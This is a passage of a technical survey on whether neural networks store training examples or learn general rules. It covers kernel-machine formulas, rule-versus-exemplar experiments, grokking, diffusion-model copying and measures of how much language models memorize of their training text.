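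The four weights look like an abstraction, but the same score can come directly from the cards. Take the dot product of the new card with each stored card, meaning the sum of their feature-by-feature products, and add it for cards in A or subtract it for cards in B. For 1110, its own record contributes 4, its exact opposite 0001 in category B contributes another 4, and the other six cards contribute nothing. The total is again 8. In symbols, if x₁, x₂ and so on are the stored cards and aᵢ is +1 for a card in A and −1 for a card in B, then

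w = Σ aᵢ xᵢ, and therefore w · x = Σ aᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The left side of the second equation uses one summary w, and the right side uses a store of examples and a measure of similarity. The two sides give the same score for every possible card, even after a deletion. Subtracting 1110 from the weights leaves (3, 3, 3, 5) and a score of 4 for that card, and dropping its term from the sum also leaves 4.

However, the weights are not enough to identify the cards that produced them, because four copies of 1111 in category A and no cards in category B would also give (4, 4, 4, 4).

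A kernel extends this from the dot product to other measures of similarity. It is a similarity function that equals the dot product of two items once each has been recoded as a suitable, usually longer, list of features. A kernel machine predicts from a weighted sum of the kernel similarities between a new item and the training items. The exemplar model's similarity function is a kernel. For cards with four features, the longer list has sixteen entries, one for each combination of features, from none to all four. The summed similarity to category A can therefore be written as sixteen weights, without a separate record of any card. Subtracting the contribution of 1110 from those weights deletes that card and gives exactly the same answers as the exemplar model in the table. This supports Barsalou's argument. The deletion test shows how much the answer for an item depends on that item's own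 contribution, whether or not the model keeps the contribution as a separate record.

Parts of real networks can also be written both ways. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) shows this for the linear layer, a standard component that multiplies its input by a table of weights. Each training input changes the table by an amount that depends on the input and on an error signal. The trained layer's output is therefore exactly equal to the output of its initial weights plus a sum of all the error signals from training, each weighted by the similarity between its input and the current one. The mathematics dates from work on single-layer networks in 1964.

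Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is forgotten in the second form, and that the only limit is on retrieval. But this is true of any linear layer trained this way, including one that has learned something very general. The second form also grows with every training input, while the table of weights stays the same size. Irie and colleagues point out that other, more compact stores could reproduce the same weights, so the weights can be interpreted as something other than a store of training inputs.

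### Whole networks as kernel machines

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) extended the idea from single layers to whole networks. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The gradient of the network's output for an item x lists how much that output would change if each weight increased slightly. When the network trains on an item xᵢ, the weights move along the gradient for xᵢ, by an amount that depends on the error. The output for x then changes in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. If the two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways, training on xᵢ has a large effect on the output for x.

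Adding up these effects over all the items and all of training gives the finished network's output:

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σ ∫ Lᵢ′(t) · Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Here f₀ is the network before training, and Kₜ is the dot product of the two gradients at time t. Lᵢ′ measures how the error on item i would change if the network's output for that item increased slightly. Domingos uses the term "path kernel" for the total of Kₜ over training. He concludes that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples", and doubts the common view that deep learning works by discovering new representations of the data.

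The formula does not justify such a strong conclusion. An ordinary kernel machine gives each training example a fixed coefficient, but Domingos acknowledges that the coefficients in this formula vary with the new item x. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence difficult to interpret. They point out that the exact match is between a kernel machine and the rate at which the network's output changes at each moment of training.

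A more serious problem is that the measure of similarity is itself learned. It depends on the current weights, which depend on all the training data so far. Suppose a network learns to tell dogs from cats only by whether they bark. It could then treat two barking animals as almost identical, whatever their size or coat. The formula would still be a sum over training examples, but the similarity measure would contain the rule, much as an exemplar model can behave like a rule when it attends to a single feature.

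Mathematicians can avoid this complication by studying infinitely wide networks, whose kernel stays fixed during training under certain conditions. Guo, He and Morel (2026) note in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that the kernel does not stay fixed in networks of finite width, and that the best real networks substantially outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts. In their small experiments, the kernel changed during training until it reflected the categories the network was learning.

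Later work has relaxed the theorem's technical assumptions but still relies on a learned similarity measure. Domingos's proof requires infinitely small training steps. Courtois and colleagues derived a version for steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact formula for finite classification networks. Guo and colleagues cover training on random batches of data and common variants of gradient descent such as Adam, but only for the network's expected output and with a small error.

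Because the theorem applies so widely, it can't show whether a particular network has memorized or generalized. The formula describes the networks that solved simple tasks perfectly in a study by Courtois and colleagues. It also describes networks in that study that were given a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, and failed on examples too different from their training data.

The formula doesn't give a simple way to delete an example either. Dropping one example's term from the sum leaves the other terms unchanged, but training without that example would have changed them, because the network would have made different errors on the other examples and developed a different measure of similarity. In the four-weight classifier, dropping a term and retraining without the card gave the same result only because each card's contribution was independent of the others.

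## Do neural networks generalize from similar examples or from rules?

The kernel formula describes two kinds of network equally well: one that has learned the rule "green things are daxes" and one that compares each new object with the objects in its training data. Experimenters can tell them apart by controlling the training data, as psychologists do, and then testing the network on a combination of features it has never seen.

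### The partial-exposure test

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) built a test of this kind, illustrated with objects that vary in colour and shape. Green objects are called "dax" and purple objects "fep", whatever their shape. After training, every learner has to name a green circle, which none has seen before. The three conditions differ only in the training items.

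| Condition | Training items | Name from a rule | Name from overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either | either |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | either |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well, so the learner's answer only shows which feature it picks up more easily. In the zero-shot condition, only colour can be the rule, because all the training items have the same shape. But a learner that relies on similarity gives the same answer as one that uses the rule, since the green circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep.

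Partial exposure separates the two. One diamond is a dax and the other is a fep, so shape can't be the rule, and a rule learner still answers "dax". For a similarity learner, the green circle now has its colour in common with a dax and its shape in common with a fep, so neither name is clearly better. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore define their score as

score = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

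with both accuracies measured on the combination left out of training. A rule learner scores zero. For the basic exemplar model, suppose that each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.3, and that green diamonds appear twice as often under partial exposure to keep the two categories equal in size. The model then names the green circle correctly 77 per cent of the time after zero-shot training and 61 per cent after partial exposure, a score of 0.16.

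Dasgupta and colleagues first tested the score on simple learners whose workings they knew. A linear classifier with one weight per feature scored zero. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to stored training points, scored high, and small neural networks fell in between.

They then trained a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The irrelevant feature was the word "film", which appeared in about half the reviews of each kind. All the test reviews contained the word and had the same sentiment. After training only on reviews without "film", the network classified 84 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Adding training reviews that contained "film" and had the opposite sentiment to the test reviews lowered its accuracy to 30.1 per cent.

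In the cue-conflict condition, the network's accuracy was only 19.7 per cent, whereas a learner undecided between the word and the sentiment would have scored about 50 per cent. The network did worse because the word was much easier to learn than the sentiment, so part of the drop reflects a bias towards the easier feature.

Dasgupta and colleagues ran a better check on photographs of celebrities, where they could compare six pairs of features. The score was higher when one feature was easier to learn, but it stayed positive even after they adjusted for this. In one case, image networks learned to tell men from women and were tested on blond men. They were right 75.1 per cent of the time when the training data contained no blond people, and 60.2 per cent when it included blond women. A different mixture of training images, with the same correlation between sex and hair colour, caused no such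 drop.

These networks seem to use more features than they need, and the score helps to predict their mistakes. It is much weaker evidence of what they store. A prototype model also gets a positive score, although it stores only two averages. With the same settings as before, its accuracy on the green circle falls from 77 to 65 per cent because the average fep has become partly circular. In their own checks, Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar result for a linear classifier with the product of the two features as an extra input. It scored clearly above zero, although it stores a few weights and no examples. Conversely, an exemplar model that uses only colour scores zero, like a rule learner.

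### Information in the weights and in the context

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the partial-exposure test separately on information in a transformer's weights and in its context. They trained small transformers on artificial items made of two strings of numbers, so that neither feature was easier to learn than the other. When the labels stayed fixed throughout training, the transformers had to store them in their weights, and they generalized entirely by rule. When the labels changed from one sequence to the next, the transformers could find them only in the context, and they chose about equally between the two possible labels, as a similarity learner would.

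The first result conflicts with how the film-review and face networks behaved, though they also relied on their weights. The networks had different designs, and Chan and colleagues' artificial features were much cleaner than anything in a photograph. Either difference could explain the conflict, so we can't conclude that networks in general use similarity to generalize from what is in their weights.

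Chan and colleagues also tested language models already trained on ordinary text. They described objects with colour and shape words, gave them nonsense names in the context, and used each model's cue-conflict answers as a baseline. A model with 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights) was partly rule-based, a 7-billion-parameter model less so, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly at all. Testing what these models had in their weights would have required retraining them. Small transformers also became rule-based in context once their training sequences required it, so Chan and colleagues suggested that the structure of language pushes large models toward rules too. The models date from 2022, so the size at which they became rule-based is a poor guide to current systems.

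Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, studied what happens inside a model when it sees several members of a category. They gave lists of four words from one category, such as four sports, to five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how the first three words changed the model's internal state at the fourth. To predict this change, they averaged the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the four words before the model takes account of context. They then applied a transformation that strengthens some features and weakens others, using the same one for every category.

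For new lists, the predictions reached more than 80 per cent of the best possible score in most layers. A more flexible transformation did no better, and one that could not reweight the features did much worse. The best possible score was modest because word order also affected the internal state, and an average ignores order. Lepori and colleagues also added the measured changes to a model's internal state, which made other members of the category more likely as the next word.

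This looks like a prototype with learned attention weights. But Lepori and colleagues compared only ways of transforming the same average, so their experiment does not show that a prototype model beats an exemplar model. Because the transformation is linear, transforming the average gives the same result as transforming each word and then averaging. The four words also remain in the context, where the model can still use them individually.

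### Invented words and missing sums

In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tested whether an exemplar model or a rule-learning model better predicts how GPT-J, an older language model with public training data, turns adjectives into nouns. In English, "available" becomes "availability", but "selfish" becomes "selfishness". The researchers fitted the rule-learning model and an exemplar model called the generalized context model to words from GPT-J's training data, then compared their predictions with GPT-J's choices for 200 invented adjectives.

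The exemplar and rule models made identical predictions for adjectives ending in "-able" or "-ish", which nearly always follow one pattern, so rule-like answers on these words are not evidence of a rule. Adjectives ending in "-ous" and "-ive" vary more. The best exemplar model matched 70 per cent of GPT-J's choices for "-ous", compared with 66 per cent for the best rule model. For "-ive", the figures were 69 and 66 per cent, which is not a reliable difference. These match rates are low for a choice between only two endings, so neither model describes GPT-J very well.

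The effect of word frequency is more persuasive. GPT-J favoured the correct form more strongly for common nouns than for rare ones, even with the most regular endings. If it formed regular nouns purely by rule, their frequency in training should not matter. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that it forms none of these nouns by rule. The result shows that individual words leave traces in the weights, but a network that had also learned a rule could produce the same effect.

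Removing training examples is a more direct test of how much a model depends on them. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, another early language model, to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. When they chose the test sums at random, the model got every one right. They then held out a block of 441 neighbouring sums, with both numbers near 50, and trained on the remaining 95 per cent or so. Accuracy dropped sharply inside the block, although a model that had learned to add digit by digit would not have needed those sums. They call this "case-based reasoning", but say the term describes the model's behaviour and doesn't mean that it looks up stored cases. They also fine-tuned language models to write out the rules of addition and follow them step by step. After training on numbers of up to five digits, these models were over 95 per cent accurate on numbers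 of up to twelve digits.

Transformers can generalize without depending on nearby examples. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers on rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld the answer for one of them throughout training.

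Similarity leads to the wrong answer here, because changing any one cell changes the result. All three of the missing pattern's closest neighbours therefore have the opposite answer. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the exemplar model's similarity scores for a mismatch in each cell, then

similarity to patterns with the right answer − similarity to patterns with the wrong answer = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃) − 1

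This is negative unless all three scores are zero, so no setting of the attention weights helps. With scores of 0.3, the exemplar model is right only 23 per cent of the time.

Some of the transformers found the answer anyway. They had to predict several steps ahead, so a wrong guess about the missing pattern caused errors in later predictions that did count in training. At first, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. With longer training on the patterns that had failed, 47 of 60 did. In the successful networks, the rule showed up in the internal features. A standard classifier always got the missing pattern wrong when given the raw cells, but got it right 94 to 100 per cent of the time when given the last layer's features. Gray's result shows that transformers can learn a rule that can't be inferred from similarity between the inputs, but not how often large language models do so.

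A network's design can also make a rule easier to learn. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, trained networks to copy five-digit binary numbers but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. An ordinary network copied 12 per cent of the odd numbers correctly. A network that used the same weights at every position copied all of them, because what it learned about a 1 in other positions also applied to the last digit.

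The wording of the training data also affects how a model generalizes. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) trained a small language model on stories containing invented facts, such as that "pezzdens" are fast. When the stories repeated the fact, the model learned the plain statement well, but details that should have made speed more likely raised its probability in only 3 per cent of tests. When the stories showed how speed depended on circumstances, such details raised it in 62 per cent of tests, but the model retained the plain statement less well. A mixture of both, with individual examples and exceptions added, gave the best overall result, a still modest 51 per cent. In larger public models, repetition was weakly correlated with less flexible answers, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

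### Category averages inside image classifiers

The last layers of image classifiers provide the clearest case of something like a prototype. An image network turns each picture into a list of features and then chooses a category from that list. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training such networks after they had stopped making errors on the training images. The features of all the training images in a category moved closer and closer to the category's average, and the averages spread out until they were equally far apart. The network's decisions approached a simple rule:

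chosen category = the category c for which the distance from h(x) to μ_c is smallest

Here h(x) is the features of image x, and μ_c is the average of those features over the training images in category c. Papyan and colleagues found this "neural collapse" in three network designs on seven image datasets. The networks' classifications of new images also came to agree with the rule, and their accuracy on those images usually rose slightly.

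The formula is that of a prototype model, but an exemplar model would make the same choices at full collapse, when all N training images in a category have the same features. We therefore can't use the last layer to tell the two theories apart in that case. A new image's total similarity to the N training images is N times its similarity to their average, and N makes no difference when the categories are equally large.

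A network whose last layer has collapsed can also still retain information about individual examples. Suppose that one photograph of a cat is labeled "dog" and the network has learned to repeat the mistake. The photograph's last-layer features must then lie close to the dog average, while those of other cats lie elsewhere. Something in the earlier layers must respond to that particular photograph, much as a person needs some record of "livazo" to classify it correctly.

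Outside the training data the collapse is less complete, so prototype and exemplar theories can make different predictions. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* tested both on more than 500,000 human judgments of 10,000 photographs, none of which the image networks had trained on. Prototype models predicted people's choices about as well as exemplar models did. One caveat in the paper is that the networks had learned features that make categories easy to separate with simple boundaries, which favours prototypes. But the two kinds of model also performed similarly on raw pixels, and in simulations the exemplar model's usual advantage on complicated categories disappeared when items had many features and there were many examples. The choice of features affected the predictions far more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars.

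## When does a network store examples, and when general features?

Researchers find it hard to see directly what a large network has stored, but a very small network stores little enough to plot in full on a page. By changing the amount of data, the size of the network or the length of training, they can see when it shifts from storing examples to storing general features.

### Inside a network with two hidden units

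In this research, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. A network with two hidden units has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than two features if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works best when few features are present at once, because overlapping features interfere mainly when they occur together.

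Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, asked whether a network could store training examples in the same way. Their toy network is trained to compress an input with 10,000 possible features into two numbers and rebuild the input from them. Each feature is present 0.1 per cent of the time, so a typical input contains about ten.

After training on a few inputs, the network had spaced those inputs evenly around a circle. Five inputs formed a pentagon, for example, while the features' directions looked randomly scattered. After training on many thousands of inputs, five of the features formed a pentagon instead, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. The same two units can therefore store either individual examples or general features.

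Between these extremes, error on new inputs rose to a peak and then fell as the dataset grew. Henighan and colleagues found similar peaks in networks with more hidden units.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the experiment, tested two explanations for the switch. If the network switches because it runs out of room for individual inputs, a stronger penalty on large weights should make it switch earlier, but the penalty made no difference. The results better fit the other explanation, that a network can distinguish features only after each has appeared several times in different combinations. Whether features were common or rare, the switch came once each had appeared about ten times, although the pattern was less clean in networks with more hidden units.

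Jermyn also repeated a single input in a dataset of 30,000, which was large enough for the network to learn general features. Two or three copies had no visible effect. With five copies, the network represented the input with its own direction, which replaced one of the five general features. A network can therefore learn general features and still store a repeated training example separately.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a set of informal research notes, later revised part of this account. The confusing behaviour at intermediate dataset sizes came largely from training runs that had got stuck. The original networks had switched to general features at around 10,000 inputs, but with better-tuned training, storing the inputs gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000. The switch therefore depends on how training searches for a solution as well as on which solution fits the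 data best.

With more than about 1,000 inputs, the better-trained networks also began to store clusters of inputs with shared features rather than single inputs. These clusters resemble Lee and Vanpaemel's partly merged categories, which lie between separate exemplars and a single prototype.

### Grokking

Some networks switch from storing examples to using general features during a single training run. The standard example is a network that learns to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. It trains on only some of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon gets all of those right but fails on the others, and only much later becomes nearly perfect on them too. Alethea Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization "grokking" in 2022.

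Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, build on a 2023 explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which two circuits, or parts of the network that carry out a computation, compete to produce the answer. One forms quickly and memorizes the training sums. The other calculates the answer, and it forms more slowly but needs smaller weights. Training in these experiments includes weight decay, a constant pull on all the weights towards zero, so the circuit that needs smaller weights gradually takes over.

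Memorization takes more of a network's resources with every additional training sum, while calculating the answer takes the same amount. Below a critical dataset size, memorization therefore needs fewer resources than calculation, and the network never generalizes. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a network with a hidden layer of 64 units needed about 3,000 training sums to generalize, and one with 32 units needed about 4,000. Networks trained on slightly fewer sums than their critical number ended up with a mixture of the memorizing and calculating circuits and got only some of the new sums right. When a network also had to memorize unrelated random material, it needed to be about 1,570 times larger before it learned to add.

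The relationship between a network's size and the data it needs to generalize may depend on the task. The results above seem to suggest that larger networks need less data, but *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) found that larger language models needed more in a grokking set-up. The difference may arise because ordinary language has no single short rule that gives every answer.

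Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain grokking as a race. They trained small transformers on division with remainders and measured how long each took to answer unseen problems correctly. Separately, they measured how long the same transformers took to memorize an equal number of random answers. Memorization time followed the approximate formula

memorization time ≈ 12 · exp(11.1 · f)

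where time is in passes through the data and f is the fraction of the network's storage capacity that the random answers would fill. If they would fill half the capacity, memorization takes about 3,100 passes. In a network five times larger, they fill a tenth of it, and memorization takes about 37.

Small networks therefore memorized so slowly that they found the general solution first, even when they had enough capacity to memorize everything. Larger networks memorized first and generalized later (grokked). The network size at which memorizing and generalizing took equally long closely tracked the size at which grokking began, but was typically about 48 per cent higher. The comparison covers only ten datasets. Song and Ye also predicted that above a certain dataset size, no network of any size would grok consistently. This was roughly right, though the actual cut-off was somewhat higher.

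### Attractors and image generators

An associative memory is a network that restores a stored pattern from a damaged copy. It assigns a number, called an energy, to every possible pattern, and changes its input step by step so that the energy falls. Each stored pattern has lower energy than the patterns similar to it, so the network changes those patterns into the stored one, which is called an attractor. If the network stores too many patterns, they interfere with each other and create "spurious" attractors that match none of them.

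Diffusion models work in a similar way. They learn to remove noise from training images, then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Pham's doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), treats them as associative memories. In its simplest example, the training items are points on a circle. With two points, the model forms a valley around each. With nine, it also forms valleys where there is no training point. With a thousand, the valleys have merged into a flat ring, so the model can generate points all around the circle.

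Pham found the same sequence with four sets of images. Models trained on small sets copied their training images, and models trained on large sets produced new and varied ones. In between, the models sometimes generated near-copies of an image that was unlike anything in the training set. Such an image, a spurious attractor, resembles the echo in Hintzman's memory model, which can also match no stored item. But the echo exists only when someone consults the memory, whereas a spurious attractor persists in the trained network. So if a model keeps producing the same image from different starting noise, the image may be a memorized training example or one the model never saw.

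The length of training matters too. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the formula that would minimise a diffusion model's training error. This formula is closely related to the exemplar model. It adds up a noisy image's similarity to every training image, with similarity falling exponentially with the squared distance, and moves the noisy image towards the training images it most resembles. With any realistic number of training images, this process ends by reproducing one of them.

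Real diffusion models often produce new images, so something must keep them from reaching this formula. Bonnaire and colleagues trained a network with 4 million weights on different numbers of small grey photographs of faces. For n photographs, they found approximately

time to generate good images ≈ 100,000 training steps

time to begin copying ≈ 300 · n training steps

A network trained on 1,000 photographs begins copying them after about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 10,000 begins after about 3 million. Between 300,000 and 3 million steps, the network trained on the larger set generates good images without copying. The delay also appeared when every step used all the photographs, so it did not arise because the network saw each photograph less often in a larger set.

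Bonnaire and colleagues attribute this order to networks' tendency to learn smooth functions first. A smooth approximation to the formula is enough to produce good faces. The sharp details that pull the output towards individual photographs take longer to learn, especially when there are more photographs. Beyond a certain number of photographs, which depends on the network, the network can't represent those details at all, so even unlimited training doesn't lead to copying.

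Grokking networks memorize first and generalize later, while these diffusion models generalize first and memorize later. In remainder arithmetic, a network can memorize a list of answers faster than it can learn the method. With faces, it learns roughly what they look like faster than it learns the details of 10,000 photographs. Training seems to reach the easier solution first, and which one is easier depends on the task, the amount of data and the network.

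### A rule and its exceptions

Many tasks require both kinds of storage. English speakers need a rule for turning "jump" into "jumped", but they have to memorize that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this problem. Most training items get their label from a rule, a weighted sum of their features. The rest are "facts", whose labels come from a coin toss. The training data doesn't mark which items are facts. The learner has to apply the rule to new items and recall the label of each fact.

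A classifier with one weight per feature can't do both well. The closer its weights come to the rule, the less information they carry about the coin tosses. A kernel machine, which predicts from similarities to training items, can do better. In the case that Farné and colleagues analyse, any suitable kernel behaves like

K(ρ) = μ₁² · ρ + μ⋆² · ρ²

where ρ is the overlap between two items, and μ₁ and μ⋆ set the strength of the two terms. The overlap is 1 for identical items and close to zero for unrelated ones. With 10,000 random features, the overlap between two different items is typically around 0.01, so ρ² is around 0.0001. The weak similarities in the ρ term add up over thousands of training items and produce the rule. The ρ² term has a noticeable effect only when the learner sees a training item again, and it supplies the correction for that item. The result is much like the combination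 Smith and Minda suggested for people, a prototype with a little memory for particular items.

The best balance depends on the share of facts in the data. For one standard kind of kernel machine, μ₁² and μ⋆² should be about equal if a tenth of the items are facts, and μ⋆² should be about five times as large as μ₁² if half are. With the right balance, the machine memorizes every fact and learns the rule as well as any machine of this kind can.

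Farné and colleagues also trained networks on real images to tell cats from dogs, and added 1,228 photographs of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. They then froze everything except the last layer and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the penalty strength that worked best on new cats and dogs still let the network reproduce all the car labels, whereas with random, untrained features, the best strength made it get many of them wrong.

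Learned features can therefore support a rule and arbitrary facts at the same time. But this test was easier than one with true exceptions, because cars look nothing like cats or dogs. A dog that the network must call a cat would be a harder case, like "livazo".

### Which comes first in a language model?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, report that language models memorize until their capacity is full and then begin to generalize. Their main evidence comes from comparing models trained on different amounts of text, rather than from following one model through training. When the text fitted within a model's capacity, the model memorized much of it and did poorly on new text. Models trained on more text than they could memorize did better on new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that a full model has to save space by sharing information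 between examples.

These comparisons do not show what a model learned first. The training runs lasted a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model with 100,000 training sequences saw each one about 20,000 times. A model could generalize early and lose the ability by the end of the run, as the diffusion models did when they began copying.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, tracked the order of events during training. They trained small transformers on an artificial language of 60 words, ten in each of six categories (A to E and U). Every sentence has one word from each of A to E, in that order, and a U word at the beginning or the end. The training data contained half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations.

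They measured how many bits of information a model needs to specify a sentence. Each halving of the probability that the model gives the sentence adds one bit. A model that knows nothing treats all 60 words as equally likely in each of the six positions. A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in the training data, has only ten choices for each word and two places for the U word:

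knows nothing: 6 · log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

knows the grammar: log₂(2 · 10⁶) = 20.93 bits

difference: 20.93 − 35.44 = −14.51 bits

Knowing the grammar alone can therefore save 14.51 bits per sentence. If a model saves more than that on its training sentences, it must have learned something about those particular sentences. It can save at most one more bit on average, because the training data contains exactly half of all grammatical sentences. The sentences left out of training are a more sensitive test, since a model that memorizes the training sentences will give them very low probabilities.

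Early in training, the scores for familiar and unseen sentences fell together towards −14.51 in all three models. The smallest model's scores stayed close to that value. The larger two models' scores later fell below it on familiar sentences and got worse on unseen ones, with the largest model changing most. By the end, the largest model gave nearly every familiar sentence a higher probability than nearly every unseen one.

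Wang and colleagues tested something like a prototype in a second artificial language, where a word from category M always comes before a word from category N. They averaged the vectors of all the M words and gave the model the result as if it were a word. Early in training, the model correctly predicted that an N word would follow. After very long training, the largest model no longer did, although it still usually predicted correctly after real M words. By contrast, when people forget dot patterns, their performance declines more slowly on the prototype than on the patterns they studied.

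Capacity helps to explain which of the models memorized. It takes about 100,000 bits to specify which half of the 100,000 combinations was in the training data. At the roughly 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, the three models could hold very roughly 7,000, 100,000 and 750,000 bits. The smallest hardly memorized, the middle one memorized moderately and the largest memorized strongly. The two studies therefore agree quite well about the result of long training. They disagree only if "memorize until capacity is full, then generalize" is read as the order of events within a run. The results of Wang and colleagues count against that reading, and so do the small networks of Song and Ye, which generalized first with capacity to spare.

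The artificial language may favour this order because its categories are perfectly regular and each word appears thousands of times. Wang and colleagues also trained without weight decay. According to the two-circuit account of grokking, weight decay could later have pushed the models back from memorized sentences towards the grammar.

The pattern is less clear in real text. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and saved copies from throughout training. They chose 64 passages that a finished model could continue word for word and 64 that it could not. Within the first 1 per cent of training, the model already predicted the memorized passages better than the others. By step 10,000, it correctly predicted more than 80 per cent of the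 words and word pieces it was tested on in the memorized passages, almost double the share for the others. Scores on a test of basic grammar levelled off at around the same time.

Eichin and colleagues first say that memorization happens "during or even before" basic generalization, and later say that the two happen in parallel. The later description fits the evidence better. Grammar scores level off when the model's learning of grammar slows down, so that learning must have started earlier. The study also selected passages because the model eventually memorized them, so it can't show how much of the model's early learning was memorization. In its first training steps, a model could learn mostly general patterns of English and still memorize a few passages.

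The study also suggests why some passages must be repeated to stay memorized. Learning from other text tended to undo the memorization of passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, so the model had to keep relearning them. There was little such interference for memorized passages that appeared five times or fewer. Both findings rest on simulated training steps, because the data saved from the original runs was not enough to reconstruct the real steps.

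The three studies mostly measure different things. Morris and colleagues compare finished models, Wang and colleagues follow typical sentences through training, and Eichin and colleagues follow passages they already know the model will memorize. A language model can memorize a few passages from the start while it learns general patterns from most of its text. With enough repetition, it can later memorize much more.

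## How much of their training text do large language models store?

Published figures for how much a large language model has memorized range from under 1 per cent of its training text to almost all of a particular novel. These figures can all be right, because researchers measure memorization in different ways and models memorize some texts far more than others.

### Three measures of memorization

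The most common measure is extraction, which tests for verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce training text word for word. Researchers give a model the opening of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual test has a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation (about 25 to 40 words each). In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a continuation extractable if the model reproduces it exactly while always choosing the most likely next token.

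Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a score for how much a model's success on an item depends on having trained on that very item:

score for item i = P(right on i after training on all the data) − P(right on i after training on all the data except i)

Counterfactual memorization is the probability that a network gives an item's label after training on that item, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. Both probabilities are averages over many training runs, since each run involves chance. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cat labeled "chair". A network that trained on the photograph may answer "chair", but one that didn't will not, so the score is high. A similar subtraction measures cross-influence, the effect of one training item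 on the model's answers to others. Carlini and colleagues point out that measuring counterfactual memorization takes hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is impractical for a large language model.

Morris and colleagues measure memorization in bits. They compare the probability that a model gives a passage with the probability from a second, more general model:

bits memorized = log₂(p_model / p_general), or zero if this is negative

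The general model represents what a good predictor would expect anyway, as did the grammar baseline that Wang and colleagues used for their artificial language.

These measures can disagree about a single sentence. Suppose the training data contains "The code for the garden gate is 4829", and a general model gives all 10,000 possible codes the same probability. The first three rows of the table show possible results for this sentence. The last row shows a sentence that anyone could complete, such as one containing the sequence "4826, 4827, 4828, 4829".

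| Case | Probability of "4829" | Extractable? | Feldman's score for one copy | Bits memorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, weakly learned | 1% | no, if another code is likelier | about 0 | 6.6 |
| One copy, well learned | 99% | yes | about 1 | 13.3 |
| A thousand copies | 99% | yes | about 0 | 13.3 |
| Predictable sentence | 99% | yes | about 0 | 0 |

With a thousand copies, Feldman's score is near zero because removing one leaves 999. The number of bits depends on which general model is used. If that model has also memorized the gate code, the count falls from 13.3 bits to zero. This could happen in Morris and colleagues' tests on real text, where the general model had trained on the same passages and many more.

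### Size, repetition and prompt length

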